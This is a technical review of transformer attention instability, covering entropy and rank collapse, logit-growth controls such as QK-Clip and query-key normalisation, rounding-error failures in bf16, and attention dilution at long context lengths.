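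The spectral norm can therefore grow by at most a fraction τ in one step if $\alpha\,\sigma_1(U)\le\tau\,\sigma_1(W)$. When the scheduled learning rate would break this condition, AdamW² lowers it for that matrix to

$$\alpha=\tau\,\frac{\sigma_1(W)}{\sigma_1(U)}.$$

Suppose τ is 0.004, *W* has a spectral norm of 10 and *U* has one of 50. A learning rate of 0.001 would let the norm of *W* grow by up to 0.5%, which is more than τ allows, so the optimiser cuts the rate to 0.0008. If the growth would stay within τ, the optimiser uses the scheduled rate. Unlike σReparam, the rule doesn't change the model's design. It also doesn't limit how large the weights can eventually become, since a norm that grows by 0.4% at every step doubles in 174 steps.

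The ordinary models crashed without warmup. With AdamW², models without warmup did about as well as ordinary ones with it:

| Model | Measure | AdamW with warmup | AdamW² without warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 86 million parameters | Accuracy | 80.22% | 80.58% |
| ViT-L, 307 million | Accuracy | 81.65% | 81.82% |
| Swin-S, 50 million | Accuracy | 83.02% | 83.14% |
| Swin-B, 88 million | Accuracy | 83.48% | 83.44% |
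| GPT-S, 125 million | Loss (lower is better) | 2.848 | 2.840 |

Swin is an image transformer that computes attention within local windows. The differences are small, so AdamW² can replace warmup, but there is little sign that it improves the finished model. AdamW² also worked on larger models. A Vision Transformer with about a billion parameters crashed within a few steps under AdamW without warmup and had one loss spike with warmup, but it trained smoothly under AdamW². A 774-million-parameter GPT reached a validation loss similar to its counterpart's, although training stopped after 100,000 of the usual 600,000 steps.

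These results are strong evidence that fast early growth of the weights causes the crashes. They are weaker evidence that spectral energy concentration is the cause, because the rule limits how fast the largest singular value grows but not how energy is divided among the others. The rule also acts on matrices outside attention. The learning rates it produced looked somewhat like a warmup schedule with different values for different layers, and a slower start could prevent many kinds of failure.

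### Logit variance and the spread of eigenvalues

Hong and Lee explain falling entropy without using rank. In their account, the softmax is too sensitive to the variance of the logits in a row. They proved that, for *n* independent normal logits with mean 0 and variance σ², the expected entropy always falls as the variance rises. For small variances it is approximately

$$\log n-\frac{(n-1)\,\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

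Their example has 200 tokens and a maximum entropy of 5.3 nats. The row they plotted had entropies of 4.9, 3.7, 2.3 and 0.012 nats at standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

They compared the softmax with a ReLU kernel, which sets negative components of the queries and keys to zero, takes dot products and divides each by their sum. Doubling all queries and keys then multiplies every score by four, and the division cancels the change. Entropy stayed around 5.0 nats at all four settings. In the tiny attention-only model described earlier, the ReLU kernel had a learning-rate sensitivity of 1.03, less than half that of ordinary attention. This supports the view that the softmax's response to large logits contributes to instability, whatever the rank of the attention matrix.

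High variance alone does not produce malignant collapse. If 200 queries each pick one of 200 tokens independently at random, about 127 different tokens receive attention, so the attention matrix has a rank of about 127. Nearly all queries pick the same token only if their logits are related, as they are when *M* is concentrated.

Hong and Lee's explanation of exploding gradients also fails to separate the two kinds of collapse, because it uses the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which is 2 for both *I* and *C*. The spectral norm does separate them, since it is 1 for *I* and 2 for *C*, and would be 1 and 14 with 197 tokens. It is the most that an attention matrix can amplify gradients flowing back to the value vectors, so this difference fits the finding that training fails with the second pattern but not the first.

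Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, studied the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix, which can be negative, unlike singular values. "Concentrates" in their title means that the eigenvalues cluster closely around a common value, which is nearly the opposite of spectral energy concentration. They argued that clustering around a nonzero value helps avoid both entropy collapse and rank collapse.

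For a given sum of eigenvalues, spreading them evenly keeps the spectral norm of a symmetric matrix small. If 128 eigenvalues add up to 128, for example, the norm is 1 when each eigenvalue is 1, but 128 when one is 128 and the rest are 0. A smaller norm raises the minimum entropy in the theorem of Zhai and colleagues. Keeping the sum away from zero stops *M* from becoming so small that attention turns uniform. Bao and colleagues derived both effects from bounds, which show that collapse can be avoided but don't guarantee that it will be.

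The experiment penalised large eigenvalues while holding the sum near 1. In a one-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, stronger regularisation gave higher attention entropy and better predictions. The theory mainly covers one-layer models, treats token vectors as a random walk, and replaces the softmax with straight-line segments.

Bao et al. and Qi et al. agree that an even spectrum is safer than one dominated by a few directions, but they differ on how much entropy accompanies it. The size of the eigenvalues can explain the difference. When the eigenvalues are equal and positive, small values make attention nearly uniform, with high entropy, while large values bring it close to the identity matrix, with low entropy.

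### Rank collapse at the other end of the scale

Rank collapse usually refers to the token vectors, which become nearly the same, while Qi and colleagues measure the rank of the attention matrix. The two are related because attention of rank 1 gives every position the same output. Uniform attention does this just as completely as *C* does:

| Attention among four tokens | Entropy of each row (nats) | Rank | Spectral norm | What each position receives |
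|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all four | 1.39 | 1 | 1 | The average of all values |
| Each to itself (*I*) | 0 | 4 | 1 | Its own value |
| All to token 1 (*C*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | The value of token 1 |

The classic theory of rank collapse covers networks made only of attention layers. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, restate the 2021 theorem of Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas. Let $R_L$ be what remains of the token vectors after *L* layers once the part common to all of them is subtracted. Then

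$$\lVert R_L\rVert\le k^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\lVert R_0\rVert^{3^L},$$

where *k* depends on the weights and the number of heads. With *k* = 1 and a starting value of 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than one hundred-millionth after three. If *k* is large, the limit can grow instead, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

Skip connections greatly slow this loss. When Masumura and Taki removed them from a small Vision Transformer, accuracy on a ten-category image task fell from 63.7% with two layers to 48.6% with eight and 10%, the chance level, with twelve. Even with skip connections, token vectors in their trained GPT-2 and Vision Transformer models often pointed in exactly the same direction, so a model can work despite partial rank collapse. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reviews work showing that local attention masks slow rank collapse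 and that normalisation layers can keep the rank from falling to 1.

Rank collapse in deep networks can come with high entropy. In *Force without transmission* (2026), collapsed networks had a normalised entropy of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy ones. None of the eight collapsed networks in the main study recovered in 4,000 further training steps, and adding terms to the loss did not restore their rank.

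### How the starting weights select a failure

Giorlandino and Goldt put rank collapse and entropy collapse into one theory of transformers before training. With random starting weights, the logits in a row behave like random numbers from a normal distribution. The authors write their standard deviation as $\beta\sqrt{\log n}$ and use a model of disordered materials from statistical physics to work out what the softmax does. In the limit of very long inputs, behaviour changes sharply at

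$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}},$$

where ρ is the average cosine similarity between token vectors, normalised to a fixed length. For unrelated tokens ρ is 0 and the threshold is 1.41. With 1,024 tokens, this corresponds to logits with a standard deviation of 3.7.

Below the threshold, attention spreads widely and the layer's outputs become nearly the same, which is called rank collapse. Above it, a few tokens determined by the random weights receive much of the attention, which is called entropy collapse. This fits Hong and Lee's results. For 200 tokens the threshold is a standard deviation of 3.3, and their entropy fell from 3.7 to 2.3 nats as the standard deviation rose from 2 to 4. The change is gradual because real inputs have finite length.

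Skip connections can counteract rank collapse, but they can't stop the softmax from concentrating on a few arbitrary tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore recommend small query and key weights with strong skip connections. They tested this on BERT-style models using short stories as training data. With β at about 0.02, a 60-layer model failed to train with a skip connection strength of 1 but trained at 1.5 and 2. With β at 1.8, a 12-layer model failed at all three strengths. They used fewer layers in that test to rule out rank collapse as the cause.

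The failures at high β count against the idea that rank separates harmful from harmless collapse. Randomly sharp attention sends different queries to different tokens, so its matrix can have a fairly high rank. The theory predicts that tokens stay distinct in this case, but the models still failed to learn. Giorlandino and Goldt argue that replacing arbitrary attention patterns with useful ones would take far too long. The crashes in Qi and colleagues' experiments are a different kind of failure, but in both cases entropy is near zero and the model is useless.

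The theory is less informative about collapse later in training. The usual starting value of β in the paper's setup was 0.02, about 70 times below the threshold, so ordinary models begin far from entropy collapse. Training then makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the assumption of random logits no longer holds. In models that mask later positions, the theory applies only to tokens far into the text.

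### Can both collapses happen together?

In malignant collapse, every row of a head's attention matrix has near-zero entropy and every position receives almost the same output. Skip connections may still keep the token vectors distinct, so the head's output can become nearly rank-one before the whole representation does.

Entropy collapse and token merging can also appear at different depths of one network. With β = 1.8, no skip connections and an average token similarity of 0.2, the threshold in Giorlandino and Goldt's theory is 1.58, so the first layer is in entropy collapse. Its output tokens have an average similarity of 0.67, which raises the next layer's threshold to 2.47. Because β is below that threshold, the second layer's attention spreads out and the tokens merge. Averaging entropy over the two layers could give an unremarkable middle value.

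### What rank adds, and where it has been tested

Checking the rank of the attention matrix as well as its entropy helps avoid mistaking a harmless head that copies each token to itself for a collapsed one. Rank also identifies rank collapse, where attention is uniform and entropy is high. The SEC index adds information about the weights and can be computed without input data.

Neither measure is enough to determine whether a low-entropy head is healthy. Many heads in working language models put most of their weight on the first token, which makes their attention both sparse and close to rank 1, like *C*. Conversely, when attention is randomly sharp, its rank looks healthy but the model fails to learn. Qi and colleagues did not test how early rank or the SEC index could predict a crash, or how often either would give a false alarm.

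The evidence that malignant collapse accompanies crashes comes from two designs, Vision Transformers and GPT-2-style language models. AdamW² has also worked on Swin and a close variant of it. None of these models had more than about a billion parameters, and none did translation or speech recognition, where Zhai and colleagues had seen entropy collapse in deep networks.

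## Which signals training runs watch and control

Zhai and colleagues proved that attention entropy can collapse only when the attention logits are large. A team training a model can therefore watch the logits instead of waiting for entropy to fall, and at least two teams have done so on large language models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a newer model. In both, the largest logit in a head triggers a correction to that head's weights. Two reports don't establish what most developers do, but the largest logit is easier to obtain than entropy, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

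### What it costs to read attention during training

Large models usually compute attention with FlashAttention, a fused kernel (one program that performs several operations in fast memory). It saves a great deal of memory by never storing the full matrix of attention weights. At 256,000 tokens, roughly the context length in one stage of Motif 3's training, that matrix would have more than 65 billion entries for a single head.

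The kernel works through the keys in blocks. For each query it keeps three running quantities:

1. *m*, the largest logit so far.
2. ℓ, the sum of $e^{s-m}$ over all logits *s* so far.
3. The sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its $e^{s-m}$.

When a new block contains a larger logit, the kernel updates *m* and rescales both sums. At the end, it divides the weighted sum of value vectors by the sum of exponentials to get the head's output. Subtracting *m* from each logit prevents overflow, since $e^{100}$ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

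The largest logit for each query therefore already exists inside the kernel, and the largest logit in the head is the maximum of these. Entropy does not, but one more running sum would provide it:

$$H = m + \log \ell - \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_j e^{s_j-m}s_j.$$

Computing attention entropy doesn't require storing the whole attention matrix, but avoiding that means either writing and maintaining a modified kernel or computing attention a second time.

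Tracking the largest logit also adds some overhead. The algorithm in *Kimi K2* treats it as a by-product of the forward pass, but Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* that extracting it from a production kernel requires invasive changes or recomputation. These accounts are compatible if the kernel computes the number but does not return it. Motif 3's developers checked the largest logit only once every ten steps.

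### Normalising the queries and keys

Query-key normalisation restrains logits by fixing the length of the vectors that produce them. Dehghani and colleagues used it in 2023 when they scaled Vision Transformers to 22 billion parameters, and Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used small models to study the instabilities of large ones. In the version now common in language models, each head does the following:

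1. It computes its queries and keys as usual.
2. It divides each vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared component).
3. It multiplies the components by learned scales.
4. It takes dot products and applies the softmax.

After the second step, a vector with 64 components always has length 8. Without the learned scales, every logit would lie between −8 and 8, and doubling the query weights would change nothing. This range still permits sharp attention, because it allows a gap of 16 between logits, well above the 11.5 needed to put 99% of the weight on one token out of 1,000. Normalisation therefore limits how fast logits can grow, but it doesn't guarantee high entropy, especially if the learned scales increase.

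Moonshot could not use query-key normalisation for Kimi K2 because the method needs the full keys, and the model stores a compressed vector for each token and never reconstructs those keys when it generates text (苏剑林 [Jianlin Su], 2025, *QK-Clip*). The team tried normalising the parts that were available, which suppressed the logits but badly hurt performance on long texts. They also tried a soft cap, which passes each logit *x* through $\tau\tanh(x/\tau)$ to keep it between −τ and τ, but the dot products before the cap kept growing.

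### How QK-Clip works

QK-Clip shrinks a head's query and key weights when its attention logits get too large, without changing the attention formula. After each optimiser step, it compares the head's largest logit in the batch, *S*, with a threshold τ, which was 100 in Kimi K2. If *S* is above τ, it multiplies both the query and the key matrix by $\sqrt{\tau/S}$.

If *S* is 400, QK-Clip multiplies both matrices by $\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.5, which cuts every logit in the head to a quarter of its value. This affects the head's attention in the same way as raising the temperature from 1 to 4. Kimi K2 needs one adjustment because each logit is the sum of a content term and a position term, and all heads in a layer share the position key. QK-Clip therefore leaves the shared key unchanged and multiplies the head's position query by the full 0.25.

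The team needed a remedy because they trained with Muon, an optimiser that makes all singular values of an update equal. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, logits quickly passed 1,000. Su suggests that Muon's updates are more likely to line up with a direction in which the weights are already large, because they push in every direction. The query and key matrices multiply each other, which compounds the growth. Weights trained with Muon also have more evenly spread singular values than weights trained with Adam, so logits can apparently explode without the spectral energy concentration that Qi and colleagues described. Su also found exploding logits in DeepSeek-V3, a published model trained with Adam.

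In Kimi K2, the largest logits in some heads first exceeded the threshold of 100 about 7,000 steps into a run of roughly 220,000. For a long time afterwards, Muon pushed the largest logits up and QK-Clip cut them back to 100. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads (about 500 of 3,904) triggered QK-Clip at least once. Then the largest logit in every head fell below 100, and QK-Clip made no more corrections. The loss curve shows no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens.

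One run can't show that training would have failed without QK-Clip, but the method seems to do little harm. In a model with 3 billion parameters, even a threshold of 30 barely changed the loss. However, QK-Clip doesn't keep entropy up. If one logit is 100 and 999 others are zero, the entropy is practically zero, but QK-Clip as used in Kimi K2 does nothing. Kimi K2 trained smoothly even though this rule allows complete collapse in any head, which suggests that runaway logit growth is more dangerous than collapse.

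### Large logits in working models

The right threshold varies. Motif 3's developers used 100 for most of training and raised it to 200 for the long-context stage. *DriveZero* (2026) uses 1,000 in a vision model for self-driving cars. It uses QK-Clip partly so that the finished model can run in 16-bit arithmetic, where large logits cause errors. The largest logit was 995 and the average output error 0.004 with QK-Clip, compared with 5,125 and 0.032 with query-key normalisation.

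Some healthy models far exceed all these thresholds. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a largest logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found 26 to 28 heads with logits above 100. These heads put most of their attention on one token regardless of its content. Further training changed the largest logit by no more than 1%. A steady rise is therefore a better warning than a high value. A high value is also a weak warning if the other logits in the row are just as high.

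Capping the logits with QK-Clip doesn't prevent every failure. In *Musec* (2026), a medium-sized GPT model trained with Muon at a learning rate of 0.5 diverged with or without QK-Clip. Limiting the spectral norm of the optimiser's momentum prevented the divergence. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) also found QK-Clip unstable at high learning rates, whereas slowing the learning of the query and key weights kept training stable. QK-Clip acts only after a logit has crossed the threshold, so it does little about large swings below it.

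### Failures that begin with rounding errors

A training run can also fail because its arithmetic is too imprecise. Many models compute attention in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 binary digits of fraction, so neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If 10,000 rounding errors of equal size all go in the same direction, they add up to 10,000 times a single error, whereas random errors mostly cancel and typically add up to only about 100 times a single error.

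In the failure that Huang and colleagues study, the bias arises when FlashAttention calculates gradients. For each token, the kernel multiplies the attention output by its gradient, component by component, and adds up the results. An error in this sum changes the query-weight update by a rank-1 matrix. If these matrices are similar across tokens, the errors build up in the same few directions.

Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, followed such a failure in GPT-2 Small, trained with Muon and bf16 attention, and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) gave a clear early warning. The norm was about 0.5 until step 56,000 and had reached 52 by step 64,000. The loss still looked healthy at 3.03 at step 60,000, but was 3.33 at step 70,000 and 5.19 at step 120,000.

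A second run, identical except for a limit on the growth of the query and key weights, survived. Li recorded detailed measurements for one of its heads:

| Step | Largest logit | Near-ties for the top logit, per row | Average weight on the top token | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 209 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 3.13 |
| 70,000 | 1,144 | 6.5 | 0.33 | 3.11 |
| 86,000 | 27,264 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 3.00 |
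| 120,000 | 2,272 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 2.94 |

The third column counts the logits within 0.001 of the row's maximum, including the maximum itself. Li argues that rounding is most dangerous when many logits are nearly equal. If Li is right, the riskiest point was around step 70,000, when attention was still fairly spread out.

The average top weight sets limits on entropy, which Li did not measure. The head's average entropy was at least 1.10 nats at step 70,000 and, with rows of up to 1,024 tokens, at most 0.82 nats at step 120,000. Entropy therefore fell while the head recovered and the loss improved, so treating falling entropy as an alarm would have been misleading in this run. The comparison covers only one pair of runs, and the detailed measurements come only from the run that survived, so we don't know how attention changed in the one that crashed.

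### Finding a fault in the weight updates

Huang and colleagues looked for a signal closer to where rounding errors enter. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token, and deliberately damaged FlashAttention's gradient calculation. In the most severe version, they removed every fraction digit from two of its inputs, so that 1.9 became 1. Two milder versions kept one or two digits.

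They then compared the weights with their values 500 steps earlier. One measure of the change was its effective number of directions, which uses the same formula as the effective number of attended tokens, exp(*H*), but takes the entropy over squared singular values instead of attention weights. Another was stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Both fall when a few directions dominate.

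At step 15,000 of the most severe run, the measurements compared with an undamaged run as follows:

| Measurement | In the recent update | In the weights themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 51% of normal | 96% of normal |
| Effective number of directions | 87% of normal | 97% of normal |

The update was 104% of its normal size, so size alone would have revealed little. The loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a language test was still improving. The loss only began to rise around step 19,000, about 4,000 steps later.

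The signal became clearer when the team tracked changes in the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the logits, instead of in the separate matrices. In the version that kept one digit, the loss began to rise at about step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective number of directions was already 25.8% below normal for the product (using a first-order approximation) and 16.6% below for the separate matrices. The calculation is fast because the change has low rank. For a matrix of size 4,000, it took 0.12 seconds instead of 3.6.

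In the mildest version, the product was 9.9% below normal at step 35,000, but the paper reports no upturn in the loss. The drop could be an early warning or a false alarm. The method also requires a normal baseline, because healthy updates can have low rank too. Huang and colleagues could compare against an otherwise identical undamaged model, which developers of a very large model normally wouldn't have.

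The study measured neither attention entropy nor the largest logit, so its results don't show how either compares with its own signal. Entropy would probably change late in response to this fault, because the errors arise in the gradient calculation and can affect attention weights only after faulty updates have altered the model.

Entropy did prove useful in the same model's router, which assigns each token probabilities across 128 specialised subnetworks, or experts, and sends it to six of them. The model already computes all 128 probabilities, so calculating their entropy takes almost no extra compute. At very high learning rates, router entropy fell and stayed low, a sign that one expert was dominating. The damaged attention barely changed router entropy, which differed from normal by less than 0.6% at step 15,000, so the two signals together help to locate a fault.

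### Steering entropy towards a target

Raising entropy is a stronger test of whether low entropy does harm than watching it fall. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) raised entropy in transformers that estimate how much future reward a robot can expect from an action. Each number describing the robot's situation or action is a token, and an extra token combines their information to produce the estimate. The transformers learn from a fixed set of recordings, partly by matching their own estimates for the next moment, so errors can compound.

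Without entropy control, average success on five tasks that involve moving two cubes fell from 46% for a network with 0.4 million parameters to 6% for one with 26 million. Attention entropy fell too, and the value estimates became jagged. This is only a correlation, since a larger network could overfit and sharpen its attention for the same reason.

TQL adds a term to the loss that rewards entropy in each layer:

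$$L_{\text{attn}}=-\alpha H,\qquad L_{\text{temp}}=\alpha\,(H-\bar H).$$

Here *H* is the layer's average entropy, $\bar H$ is the target and α sets the strength of the reward. Training the network on the first term pushes entropy up. Training α on the second term makes the push stronger when entropy is below the target and weaker when it is above. Since α is always positive, the method never pushes entropy down, so the target works more like a soft floor. For the two-cube tasks, the target was 3.0 nats in the first layer, or about 20 effective tokens, and 2.5 nats in the second.

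With TQL, performance across 25 tasks rose by 43% from the smallest network to the largest, while earlier methods lost 10.6% on average. The plain transformer in that comparison also lacked TQL's learned markers for situation and action tokens, so entropy control may not account for the whole difference. In a more direct test of entropy control, Dong and colleagues kept the same 26-million-parameter network and removed only the entropy term, and success on the two-cube tasks dropped substantially.

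The test shows that the entropy term helps, but not that higher entropy is the reason. The term changes the network's weights and can raise entropy by shrinking the differences between logits, which also makes the softmax less sensitive. Zhai and colleagues' temperature experiment has the same weakness. σReparam and query-key normalisation also raised both entropy and success in these networks, though less consistently than TQL, but an explanation based on logits fits that result equally well.

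Constantly pushing entropy towards its maximum did significantly worse than aiming for a target, and the best target differed between environments. Dong and colleagues averaged the attention of each layer's heads before computing entropy, so individual heads could stay sharp as long as they attended to different tokens. The results support keeping a layer's heads from all converging on the same few tokens, which is a weaker requirement than keeping every head's entropy high.

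### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | Attention concentrating on a few tokens | Whether they are the right tokens; faulty gradients that have not yet changed attention | A modified kernel or a second attention computation |
| Largest logit | Runaway growth in a single head | Whether other logits are equally large; failures outside attention | Small if the kernel returns it, otherwise a second computation |
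| Spectral norm of the query and key weights | Growth that makes large logits possible | How the weights act on real inputs; whether a given value is safe | A few matrix-vector products per matrix, with no input data |
| Gradient norm | Large gradients anywhere in the network | Where the trouble began; faults that build up while gradients still look normal | Very little, since training already computes the gradients |

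## Why attention spreads out as the context grows

Small attention logits protect a model from entropy collapse, but they also limit how sharply its heads can focus on a long input. Because softmax weights are always positive and sum to 1, each new token, even one irrelevant to the query, takes a little weight from all the others. Researchers call the resulting loss of weight on relevant tokens attention dilution, or dispersion.

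### How a fixed lead loses its value

Suppose that one token out of *n* is relevant, and that its logit is *D* higher than the logits of the other *n* − 1, which are all equal. Each irrelevant token then has $e^{-D}$ times the weight of the relevant one, so the relevant token's weight is

$$a=\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-D}}.$$

For a lead of 7, $e^{-D}$ is about 0.0009. That is negligible for one irrelevant token but not for thousands of them:

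| Tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Entropy (nats) | Maximum entropy | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 4.61 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 3.98 | 6.91 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 8.62 | 9.21 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 11.45 | 11.51 | 0.99 |

The head scores the relevant token highest by the same margin at every length, but at 100,000 tokens its entropy is almost the same as that of a head that ignores content.

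The relevant token keeps half the weight only if $(n-1)e^{-D}=1$, so its lead $D$ must be $\log(n-1)$, or about $\log n$. That is 6.91 at 1,000 tokens, 11.51 at 100,000 and 13.82 at a million. Keeping 90% of the weight takes a further 2.20 at any length. The required lead grows without limit, but slowly, rising by 2.30 for each tenfold increase in length.

### Why the softmax must disperse

The same thing happens when the irrelevant logits differ, provided that all logits stay within fixed limits. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, proved this for token vectors of length at most 1. If σ is the spectral norm of the query-key matrix, every logit lies between −σ and σ, so no token can lead another by more than 2σ. The largest weight in the row is then at most

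$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2\sigma}},$$

which is the dilution formula with the largest possible lead in place of *D*.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, showed that a standard transformer keeps its logits within fixed limits automatically:

1. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors come from a finite set.
2. The feedforward layers are continuous functions, so they turn a bounded range of inputs into a bounded range of outputs.
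3. Attention takes weighted averages, which can't leave the range of the values they combine.
4. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits at every layer, however long the input is.
5. If the largest and smallest logits differ by at most δ, no weight exceeds $e^{\delta/\tau}/n$ at temperature τ, and this limit goes to zero as *n* grows.

The proof requires a temperature above zero and a softmax over the whole input. It does not apply to a head that sees only a fixed window of recent tokens, because its *n* stops growing. It also does not apply to a head whose distance penalty grows without limit, because its logits have no lower bound.

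How soon a head disperses depends mostly on δ, the spread of its logits. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread while two Gemma models processed about 4,000 tokens of computer code. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.69 across heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 5.82. A head with a spread of 5.69 can't put more than 7% of its weight on any one token in an input of that length. A head with a spread of 14.78 could keep half its weight on one token in inputs of up to about 2.6 million tokens. The theorem therefore covers some heads that disperse within a few hundred tokens and others that might never disperse in practice.

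Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and name its class. There were ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The model trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. As the sets grew larger, its attention spread out towards an even distribution, and its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

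Dilution was probably not the only cause. The priorities were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the two highest shrank from 0.06 with 16 items to 0.001 with 1,024. Larger sets would have been harder even for a head whose attention stayed sharp.

### When dispersion does no harm

Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of inputs, however many it receives. For example, the maximum of a list is sharp, unlike the average. A head that estimates the overall tone of a document should spread its weight over more tokens as the document gets longer.

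Dispersion is also harmless when the amount of relevant material grows with the input. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is relevant and has a lead of 7. At 1,000 tokens, the single relevant token has 52% of the weight. At 100,000 tokens, the 100 relevant tokens together still have 52%, or about half a per cent each.

A tiny attention weight on the relevant token can be enough if the irrelevant tokens contribute nothing to the output. Liu and colleagues point out that the value matrix can map irrelevant tokens to zero. The head's output is then a scaled-down copy of the relevant value vector, and a normalisation layer can restore its length. This works less well if a skip connection adds the output to a much larger vector before the normalisation.

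### Scaling the logits with length

If the required lead grows like log *n*, an obvious remedy is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows at the same rate. Nakanishi (2025) arrived at this rule by experiment in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, training a 162-million-parameter language model with a separate learnable multiplier for each context length up to 1,024. The learned multipliers were close to linear in log *n*.

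Scalable-Softmax multiplies every logit by *s* log *n*, where *s* is a number that each head learns. A lead of *D* becomes *sD* log *n*, so the weight on the relevant token is

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-sD}}\approx\frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-sD}}.$$

If *D* is larger than 1/*s*, the exponent is negative and the weight approaches 1 as the context grows. If *D* is smaller than 1/*s*, the weight still falls towards zero, but much more slowly than before. The table uses an *s* of 0.168, the starting value Nakanishi chose when adding the method to a model already trained with ordinary softmax. At that value, the threshold is a lead of 5.95.

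| Lead *D* | Softmax, 1,000 tokens | Softmax, 100,000 tokens | Scaled, 1,000 tokens | Scaled, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.0015 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.011 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Nakanishi then trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number in longer texts. The model with Scalable-Softmax still performed well at about ten times its training length, while the ordinary model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, no head in the ordinary model put much weight on the number. Switching to Scalable-Softmax late in training or after it gave only part of the benefit.

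The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of dilution. Before these tests, Nakanishi changed a setting of the models' position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training, which harmed the ordinary model even on short texts. Some of its failures may therefore have come from this change rather than from dilution.

*YaRN* (2023) also scales the logits, as part of a method for extending a trained model's context. If the new maximum length is *r* times the old one, the multiplier is $(1+0.1\log r)^2$. This formula was fitted to the multipliers that gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Extending a model from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens gives a multiplier of 1.63, compared with 1.33 for scaling in proportion to log *n*.

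Zhang, Li and Liu (2024), in *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples*, tested YaRN with and without its logit scaling, keeping the position adjustment the same. After identical fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the average score on 12 long-text tasks was 35.7 with scaling and 34.7 without. The gain is much smaller than in Nakanishi's retrieval test, but the tasks are more realistic and the comparison is cleaner.

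Neither rule depends on how concentrated a row already is. Veličković and colleagues set the temperature from the row's entropy, lowering it when entropy was high. They fitted the adjustment to the task of finding the highest-priority item, and it raised accuracy with 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. The same adjustment did not work when they added it to an already trained Gemma 2B model that had to carry out algorithms written as text. A number in text often takes up several tokens, so a head that reads it correctly has to divide its weight among them, but the adjustment pushed entropy toward that of a head with a single target. Fine-tuning the model with the adjustment in place improved results on nearly all 30 algorithms.

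Liu and colleagues trained models to recall the last bit written in a sequence and ignore everything after it. Rewarding concentrated attention during training cut errors about tenfold but never eliminated them, and some heads learned to concentrate on the wrong position.

### How fast the multiplier should grow

Too much scaling is also harmful. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed a simplified attention layer in which queries, keys and values are all just the normalised token vectors. Every pair of different tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ, and the layer multiplies the logits by γ log *n*. Each token matches itself best, with a lead of (1 − ρ)γ log *n* over the others, so its weight on itself is

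$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-\gamma(1-\rho)}}.$$

The critical value of γ is 1/(1 − ρ). For a similarity of 0.5 it is 2, and in the limit of very long inputs a layer without skip connections has three possible outcomes:

| Scaling | Attention | Similarity of the output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 2 | Even over all tokens | 1 |
| γ equal to 2 | Half on the token itself, half over the rest | 0.8 |
| γ above 2 | All on the token itself | 0.5, as before |

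Tokens cluster in one direction (rank collapse) when the scaling is too weak, and attention becomes the identity when it is too strong. The gradients through attention also vanish below the critical value, but not above it. At realistic lengths the change is gradual. With 100,000 tokens, a token's weight on itself rises from 0.24 at γ = 1.8 to 0.76 at γ = 2.2.

Chen and colleagues also allowed the similarities to vary within a range. Under further assumptions, they found an intermediate regime in which each token attends to a small group of others, which is closer to what language modeling requires. They checked the theory on random vectors, not trained models. In a trained head, queries and keys come from different matrices, so a token's query may not match its own key best. Excessive scaling would then put all the weight on the token with the highest logit, even if it is the wrong one.

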